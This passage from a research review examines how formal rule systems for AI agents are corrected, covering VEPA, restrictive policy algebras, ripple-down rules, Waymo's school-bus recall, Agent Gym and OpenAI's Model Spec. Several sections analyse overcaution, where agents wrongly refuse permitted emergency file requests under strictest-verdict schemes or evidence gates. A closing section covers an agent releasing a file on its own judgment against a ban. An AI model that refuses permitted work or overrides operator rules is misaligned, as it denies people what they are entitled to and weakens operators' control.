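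The main advantage of formal rules is that later decisions no longer depend on how a model reads the policy. *Confidently Wrong* reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance wordings rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, though the prompt and model name stayed the same. Even an improvement can be a problem for an operator, because tests run in March no longer describe the agent in April. In the paper's alternative, a model writes the rules once and a solver applies them. This was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. However, the paper comes from Aethis, which is piloting the system. A mistake in a formal rule recurs every time the rule is applied, so a wrong translation can do more damage than a single wrong decision.

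### Finding what an exception modifies

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tested whether models can tell which rule an exception belongs to. The models had to mark the conditions and exceptions in 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, EU data protection law and company policies, and link each exception to what it limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, three leading models of late 2025 scored between 0.42 and 0.45 for marking the right passages, but only between 0.21 and 0.25 for linking them correctly. Nested exceptions were harder to link. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 on provisions with a single layer of exceptions and 0.07 on those with exceptions to exceptions.

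To build the test set, Chen and colleagues had a model draft the structure of each provision. In an audit of 200 drafts, only 80 were structurally correct without edits. Legally trained annotators corrected the drafts in about 232 hours, or six minutes per provision, so correcting such a draft adds only minutes to the delay. The annotators found the task difficult too. Before discussion, two of them agreed on the complete pattern of links only 66% of the time.

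The test set represents an exception by narrowing the general rule, so the two never apply to the same case. When exceptions overlap and it is unclear from the text which prevails, the annotators mark the provision as ambiguous. A drafting tool for operators should also flag these provisions, because choosing which exception prevails is a policy decision, and a model could otherwise make it without the operator noticing.

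### Translating sentences into rules

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translate twenty German traffic rules into the programming language Prolog. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Simplified, semi-formal English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |
| Ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
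| Ordinary English, with instructions to identify who does what, describe the scene and then write the rule | 15 of 20 |

A lead of three rules is weak evidence that the last method is better, and that method got one rule wrong that both others got right. The errors are more informative. In one translation, a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking because the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and no method captured that reason. The model could usually write an "unless" clause, but it did not consistently state which of two conflicting rules prevails. In the patient-file case, the same omission would leave rule 5, the permission, without rule 6, which gives it priority over the ban.

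Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible logic with operators for duties and permissions. They compared the results with 52 rules written by experts. The best configurations matched 36 of the 52, or 69%. Up to 81% of a model's own rules matched the experts' rules, but this measure is too strict because some unmatched rules were valid details the experts had left out.

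A translation can fail even when every line of it is correct. In one example, the code lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain clauses. The model wrote a permission for each of these cases but omitted the general ban on closing complaints. An agent that treats anything not forbidden as permitted could then close any complaint.

The models made further errors when fitting a rule into an existing rule base. When Horner and colleagues gave them the names of conditions from earlier rules, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. The models also introduced new conditions, such as "the supplier has complied with clause (c)", and then did not use them when translating clause (c) itself. An exception that depends on such a condition never takes effect, because no rule establishes the condition.

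Language models also often make mistakes when merging an amendment into ordinary text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites an experiment in which models got the consolidated text exactly right for only about half of single amendments to German statutes.

### Checking a draft

People do not reliably notice these errors by reading. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four statements that a model from January 2024 translated into code. A person accepted all four translations, but three turned out to be wrong when the paper was being prepared. One measured the distance to a satellite along the ground, so it gave zero metres for two points 400 kilometres apart in height. Newer models translate better, but mistakes of this kind are still just as hard to spot.

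An operator can look at the decisions the code produces instead of reading the code. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) take several translations of the same provision and use a solver to list the cases on which any two disagree. The operator then only has to decide those cases, as with candidate exceptions learned from examples. The method cannot reveal a mistake that all the translations share.

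Test cases have a similar weakness if their author misread the policy. Bae wrote a program for deciding whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, and compared its results with 10,901 yearly statements by the companies themselves. Adding one transitional provision, which let companies keep their old status until 2018, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The provision can be read in two ways. The readings give different results in 189 cases, and the companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. Tests written from that reading would have counted the other 59 as agreement too. An operator should therefore have someone else label some of the test cases, ideally a person who works with emergency wards.

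*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to divide work between language models and formal rules. In "Model as Author", the model drafts a rule, a program runs it against test cases that the model has not seen, and a person decides whether to adopt it. In each of five trials, a model translated a sentence about expense claims into a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after one correction. In a larger example based on EU rules for air passengers, a requested change fixed all six failing cases and broke no others.

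The wording of error messages affected how often the model repaired its draft. When the checker reported only that it "expected" a semicolon, the model fixed the draft at the first request in 5 of 10 runs. When the message explained the fix, the model did so in all 10. Handschuh and colleagues also compared automatic checks with reviews by a model. The automatic checks found every structural fault they had planted, while model reviews found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten rule bases of 64 rules each. Neither method detects a well-formed rule that passes every test but is wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

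### How VEPA edits a policy

*VEPA* presents a system that learns and amends formal rules while an agent is working. A small language model, the *parser*, turns each of the agent's actions into a *typed event*, a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part has fields with a fixed list of possible values, including "unknown" for anything the parser cannot determine.

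A rule has a condition and a decision, which is either allow or refuse. The condition lists values that certain fields must have or must not have. With a field for emergencies, rule 2 and the permission for wards could be written as follows:

- data in {client record}, recipient in {outside} ⇒ refuse
- data in {client record}, recipient in {outside}, emergency in {yes} ⇒ allow

The *scope* of a rule is the set of all events that meet its condition. Two rules *conflict* if they have opposite decisions and their scopes overlap, even if no event in the overlap has ever occurred. Conflicts are easy to check for, because two such conditions overlap exactly when every field has some value that satisfies both. VEPA also counts it as a regression if the new policy fails to decide a past event that the old one decided correctly.

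After each round of labelled events, VEPA revises the policy in these steps:

1. It separates the events that the current policy got wrong from those it got right.
2. A larger language model proposes changes, using the five edits in the table below.
3. A deterministic checker rejects any proposal with invalid or conflicting rules. For a conflict, it returns an example event, which the model sees in the next attempt.
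4. Each remaining candidate gets one score for repairing failures and another for preserving correct decisions. VEPA sets a candidate aside if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
5. It chooses one of the remaining candidates as the basis for the next proposal, favouring those whose decisions differ most from the others'. It tries up to 30 proposals.
6. It adopts the candidate whose lower score is highest.

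| Edit | Use in the patient-file case |
|---|---|
| Add | Permit sending a client record in an emergency |
| Delete | Remove rule 3, the reminder, because rule 2 already covers patient files |
| Rewrite | Narrow rule 2 so that it leaves out emergencies |
| Split | Replace rule 2 by separate bans for hospitals and for everyone else |
| Merge | Combine a ban for insurers and a ban for employers into one |

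Step 6 allows some regressions. Suppose one candidate scores 0.6 for repairs and 1.0 for preserving old decisions, and another scores 0.8 and 0.9. VEPA adopts the second, although it reverses some correct decisions. An operator who cannot accept any regressions would have to require candidates to preserve all old decisions, just as VEPA already requires them to be free of conflicts.

If the model only adds the permission for wards, the checker rejects it, because rule 2 refuses the same requests. VEPA has no priorities or defeaters, so the model must rewrite rule 2 with the further condition "emergency not in {yes}". Because VEPA bans conflicts, every exception must be written as a refinement. The ban also exposes a forgotten reminder, because rule 3 would conflict with the permission too. The narrowed rule 2 still applies to an unverified caller, because the value "unknown" is not in {yes}.

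The checker also finds conflicts that defeasible logic would not report. If another rule forbids sending files that are evidence in a lawsuit, it conflicts with the permission whenever a ward asks for such a file. Someone has to resolve the conflict before the amendment can take effect. But the checker accepts either resolution, so if no past case involves such a request, the outcome depends on the model's guess. The operator should see these choices before they become rules.

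The guarantees cover only what happens after parsing. If the parser records an insurer's request as an emergency, the rules work as written but apply the emergency permission to the insurer. VEPA also has no constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, so whether a patient file counts as a client record depends on the parser. And if the vocabulary has no field for emergencies, VEPA cannot express the exception until someone adds one.

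One safeguard is to accept a parser's reading of a source only if the parser quotes the words that support it. But when Handschuh and colleagues tested this with a small open model, the requirement also excluded correct readings, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

### How long a new rule has to wait

A rule that passes the checker may still be a bad guess. VEPA therefore keeps it inactive until enough labelled cases support it. Let s be the number of cases in its scope that agree with its decision and c the number that disagree. If every error rate is equally likely at first, the rule's error rate q then has the distribution

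q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

The rule becomes active when the system is sufficiently confident that q is below a chosen limit. If no case disagrees, the probability that q exceeds a limit τ is (1 − τ)ˢ⁺¹. Suppose an operator wants to be 90% confident that the rule errs at most 10% of the time. Then 0.9ˢ⁺¹ must be no more than 0.1. With 20 supporting cases it is 0.109, and with 21 it is 0.098, so the rule needs 21. VEPA's own settings use a stricter limit of 5% but require only about 50% confidence:

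| Contrary cases | Supporting cases for 90% confidence in at most 10% errors | Supporting cases under VEPA's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13 |
| 1 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 49 | 51 |

After 13 supporting cases and no contrary ones, there is still a 23% chance that the rule errs more than one time in ten. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because, as *VEPA* acknowledges, the model may have derived the rule from some of those same cases.

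For a rare exception, the wait is much longer than the nine days the operator took in the original story. If a ward calls once a week from 1 March and someone labels every call, the thirteenth supporting case arrives on 24 May and the twenty-first on 19 July. Under VEPA's settings, a single mistaken label would extend the wait until October. If people label only half the calls, as in most of VEPA's experiments, these periods roughly double.

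When VEPA changes a rule, it recounts the evidence from all past cases in the new scope, so the two halves of the amendment can take effect at different times. The narrowed ban can take effect at once because many ordinary requests by insurers and employers support it. The permission is supported only by the ward's request of 1 March and has to wait for more cases. Until they arrive, no active rule covers emergencies, and a fallback has to decide them. If the fallback is to refuse, the wards gain nothing from the amendment for months. If it is to ask a member of staff, the wards can get their files immediately, and the gate delays only the automation.

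Requiring this much evidence is reasonable for a rule that a model has inferred from data. It makes less sense for an exception the operator has already decided on, because the operator's authority does not depend on how often wards call. VEPA's formula counts only labelled cases, so the operator would need a way to activate such a rule directly. The only thing left to check would be whether the formal rule expresses the decision correctly, which can be done the same day with a few well-chosen test cases.

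### VEPA's results

The experiments used recorded agent actions from three safety and security benchmarks. VEPA started without any rules and made its decisions on each new batch before seeing the labels. The scores below are averages of the *F1 score* for allowing and for refusing. F1 combines the share of a system's decisions of one kind that are correct with the share of cases needing that decision that it finds, and 1 is perfect. These are the final results on a mixture of all three benchmarks:

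| Method | Score | Previously correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA, which keeps a memory of policies in ordinary language | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER, which relearns its rules from all past cases | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail, which keeps a safety checklist in ordinary language | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive | 0.76 | 6.6% |

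VEPA led by 0.09 on one of the separate benchmarks but only 0.02 on another. The scores in the table include only events that VEPA's active rules cover. This tests those rules fairly but leaves out the events on which VEPA had too little evidence to decide. By the final round, active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. When a language model handled the rest, the combined system still scored higher than the other methods.

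With 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. About one label in ten would contradict even a perfect rule, twice the gate's 5% limit, so with enough evidence the gate would switch the rule off. The result therefore needs some caution, because the score covers only decisions by active rules and does not reflect how many good rules the wrong labels kept inactive.

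Removing the checker lowered VEPA's score by 0.13. Keeping only the latest candidate during the search lowered it by 0.04, and removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03. This test counted every undecided event as an error, which favours a version without the gate because its rules take effect sooner. The gate therefore probably improves the quality of decisions by more than 0.03.

None of these tests added a single exception to a rule base written by an operator. The closest evidence is the 3.8% figure, which means 38 reversals per 1,000 previously correct decisions. That is low compared with the other methods but too high for patient files unless a person reviews the changes.

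### Repairs that can only restrict

Some systems avoid the risk of a wrong permission by making every combination of rules at least as strict as its parts. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose such a scheme for companies whose agents delegate work to one another. Each level of the company, from the whole platform down to a single agent, has its own policy. When several policies apply, the strictest security profile and the smallest budget take effect, the agent may use only tools that all the policies allow, and any requirement for human approval still holds. An agent therefore cannot gain powers by passing a task to another agent.

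A repair that uses only these operations can add or strengthen restrictions, but it cannot express the patient-file exception. Let A be the set of actions that the company's policy allows and B the set that a new policy allows. The agent may take only the actions in A ∩ B. If A does not include sending client records outside, neither does A ∩ B, whatever B contains. To help the wards, the operator has to edit A itself, and the guarantee that changes only restrict the agent does not cover that edit. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies all its inputs, but it will still be too strict if any of those inputs is.

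Their evaluation could not reveal this problem. The system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. Refusing the emergency ward would count as a correct intervention, because sending the file violated the policy. "Fail-Safe Union", a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. It follows the strictest verdict from several sources, so a single outdated source can keep blocking an exception that all the others include.

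Such schemes suit urgent restrictions, which can take effect at once because the worst they can cause is a wrongful refusal. For exceptions that permit something, the original rule must already provide a way to allow them. If rule 2 had forbidden sending client records *without a manager's approval*, a manager could have released the file on 1 March, before anyone changed a rule.

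## Records from rule systems in use

Most of the delay in the patient-file case came from people. Experiments seldom measure this kind of delay because their designers already know which exception is missing. Records from working systems can show how errors are discovered, how long people take to respond and whether a change still works months later. However, the company that runs or sells a system usually keeps its records and chooses which ones to publish.

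### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

The longest records come from pathology laboratories that use *ripple-down rules*, a method in which the expert who spots a wrong answer also writes the exception. The system stores each rule together with its *cornerstone case*, the case that prompted someone to write it. A correction takes three steps:

1. The system finds the rule that gave the wrong answer and shows its cornerstone case next to the new case.
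2. The expert enters the right answer and selects one or more features that distinguish the new case from the old one.
3. The system attaches these features and the new answer to the old rule as an exception, and stores the new case as the exception's own cornerstone.

Suppose rule 2 bans sending client records, and its cornerstone is an insurer's request for a conscious patient's file. The ward's request differs in the caller and the patient's condition. The operator selects both features, and the system attaches "if an emergency ward asks and the patient is unconscious, send the file" to rule 2. If a forger later obtains a file, the operator attaches a refusal to this exception, with a condition that distinguishes the forger's request from the ward's.

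The system checks an exception only after the rule above it has applied, so the change cannot affect requests outside rule 2. It also cannot reverse the decision in the cornerstone case, but that protects only one past decision. An exception for every unconscious patient, regardless of who asks, would also have left that decision unchanged.

*PEIRS*, an early system of this kind, wrote comments on test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a registrar in chemical pathology built about 2,000 rules and added all but about 200 of them after the system went into routine use. That is more than one new rule a day for four years. PEIRS commented on about 100 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not exchange cases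 with PEIRS.

Its commercial successor, from Pacific Knowledge Systems, has over 800 rule bases in use, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training. For one rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which fits the reported median of a minute or two.

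Additions are this fast because the pathologist has already seen what is wrong with the comment and only has to select the feature. The same person notices the error, knows the right answer and has the authority to change the rule. In the patient-file case, the ward noticed the error but only the operator could change the rule. A pathologist who reads a comment before the report goes out can also correct it before it does harm.

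That advantage shrinks as laboratories check fewer reports. Beamtree (2023), which sells the RippleDown software, states that the system automatically validated 85.4% of the 7.5 million reports that 185 rule bases processed in 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. No pathologist would have caught a wrong comment in those 6.4 million reports at this stage. The percentage shows how far the laboratories trusted their rules, not how often the rules were right.

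*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* does not report error rates over the years or how many exceptions later needed correcting. The fall in hours could mean that fewer errors remained, or that pathologists read fewer comments. The paper lists only systems that reached routine use, and it discloses that Paul Compton, one of the method's developers, has a financial interest in it through his shares in Pacific Knowledge Systems. In all but one of the industrial applications it describes, someone with previous experience of ripple-down rules had promoted them. Still, the logs are good evidence that experts can keep adding exceptions to a large rule base for years without the work getting slower.

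### The robotaxi school-bus recall

Correction takes longer when the people who see the errors cannot change the system. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

The fault that Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, looks much like a conflict between two rules. The cars were supposed to stay still for a stopped school bus, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users, some cars calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on. However, driving software consists only partly of explicit rules, and much of it recognises objects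 and predicts what other road users will do, often with models learned from data.

Waymo's cars already had the feature for making way before the fault appeared, but the feature caused trouble only after the software changed what counted as being in the way, much as a new definition can bring two existing norms into conflict. Waymo's fix resembles a priority between norms, because it stopped the cars from ranking making way above staying still.

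The table combines Waymo's dates with those in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* and the Austin Independent School District's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
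| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus and then passes it, the first event that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta |
| 29 October | The Austin district, whose bus cameras have recorded 12 passings, asks Waymo to act |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule |
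| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 passings since the start of the school year, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 cars |

Waymo finished the update 56 days after the first known event. Waymo took 38 of those days to notice the pattern, find the cause, write the change and decide to deploy it. Its monitoring had recorded the event of 22 September, three days before the first police citation linked to the fault, but Waymo recognised the event as a counterexample only later.

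Some of the five passings after 5 November may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that cannot explain the passings in January 2026. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-month.

One of these had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a car stopped for a bus on 12 January and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Ranking one rule above another could not have prevented this, because the car was acting on a wrong classification. Waymo cars may also have begun passing stopped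 school buses before the August release. Education Week (2026) reports nine such cases in Atlanta since May 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The update therefore did not stop the incidents, though it may have removed the cause that Waymo had found.

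The update may have reduced how often Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the new inquiry. If the update had halved the monthly number of passings, most could still have come afterwards. To calculate a rate, one needs to know how often the cars met stopped school buses, a figure NHTSA had requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The public cannot even see the number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

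Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a car that illegally passes a bus is cited only if someone records and reports it. Much of what outsiders know about this case comes from cameras on Austin's buses. In a city without them, the same cars could have had far fewer recorded violations.

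The Austin district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when pupils travelled, and it was still asking in January. Such a restriction prevents further errors while engineers look for a remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes similar trouble on freeways, where Waymo's cars could drive at speed into construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California did impose a restriction, barring the cars from its freeways days before Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, for which the company was still developing a remedy.

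Restrictions of this kind work when the error is going ahead with an action that should have been stopped. In the patient-file case the error was a refusal, so the equivalent would be to pass every request from a ward to a staff member until the new rule is ready.

### Agent Gym, a rule store for company agents

Recall law forces carmakers to publish dates and causes. A company that corrects an internal software agent usually has no such duty, and is more likely to publish a design or a success than a list of failed corrections. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, offer a design. Their framework, which Google Cloud researchers presented in August 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output in a separate layer. To add a correction:

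1. An expert describes the mistake in ordinary language, and a language model proposes a rule.
2. A program checks that the rule is well formed and matches the case that prompted it.
3. The program tests the rule's conditions on a sample of other cases. If the rule also matches cases that it should leave alone, the model narrows it, in up to three rounds.
4. The expert approves the rule, rejects it or asks for changes. If unwanted matches remain, the expert sees a warning.
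5. The program checks the rule against existing ones for duplicate names, clashing priorities and overlapping scopes. It then backs up the whole rule base and saves the rule with a record of who approved it, when and for which cases.

An operator can switch a rule off without deleting it, or restore a backup. This gives the company in the patient-file case a quick way to withdraw an exception. A program also decides whether a stored rule matches a case, so the same rule always matches the same cases. (In PolicyBank, by contrast, a language model has to apply the stored corrections.)

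These checks can miss errors, although Omran and colleagues write that they guarantee correct rules. If a rule wrongly matches one past case in 1,000, a random sample of 200 cases will miss the problem 82% of the time. VEPA's regression check instead covers all the labelled events it has kept. For two of Agent Gym's three kinds of correction, a language model also writes the corrected values, so identical matches can still lead to different results.

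The separate layer could also contradict the main rules book, because experts can approve individual corrections but changes to the book need wider administrative approval. For example, a correction could let the agent send files to wards while the book still bans it. Omran and colleagues intend frequent corrections to move eventually into the agent's permanent logic, but the current version does not automate this. It also has no review queues, expiry policies or record of how well each rule performs, so a correction made for a temporary problem can stay active long after people have forgotten the reason for it. Omran and colleagues propose merging overlapping rules as future work.

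The framework comes with a working example for processing invoices, including test documents and ready-made rules. Omran and colleagues call it "fully operational", but they report no data from a company that uses it, no measured time from discovery to correction, and no evidence on whether corrections hold. PolicyBank and TellOnce, by contrast, have benchmark results.

### OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec

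An organisation can also respond to unforeseen cases by writing fewer detailed rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

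In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. They must do so within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

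This approach assumes, as Hart did, that nobody can list every exception in advance. The company's agent would treat rule 2 as strong evidence of what the company wants, and an unconscious patient in an emergency ward as a possible reason to think the company wants something else. The agent might then send the file on 1 March, or at least ask a member of staff.

However, the revision is weak support for replacing a ban on sending patient files. A poor judgment about style usually results in an awkward answer, while a wrongly released file cannot be recalled, and OpenAI kept firm boundaries for its own models. The change was also only five weeks old in early December 2026, too recent to show whether models handle unforeseen cases better under it. The date of a new text doesn't reliably indicate when behaviour changes, because OpenAI still has to train or instruct its models to follow it.

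When an agent acts on judgment, its operator also has more trouble tracing what to correct later. An operator can find and narrow a written exception that led an agent to release a file. But if the agent released the file because it judged that the company would approve, the operator has to work out what led to that judgment before changing anything.
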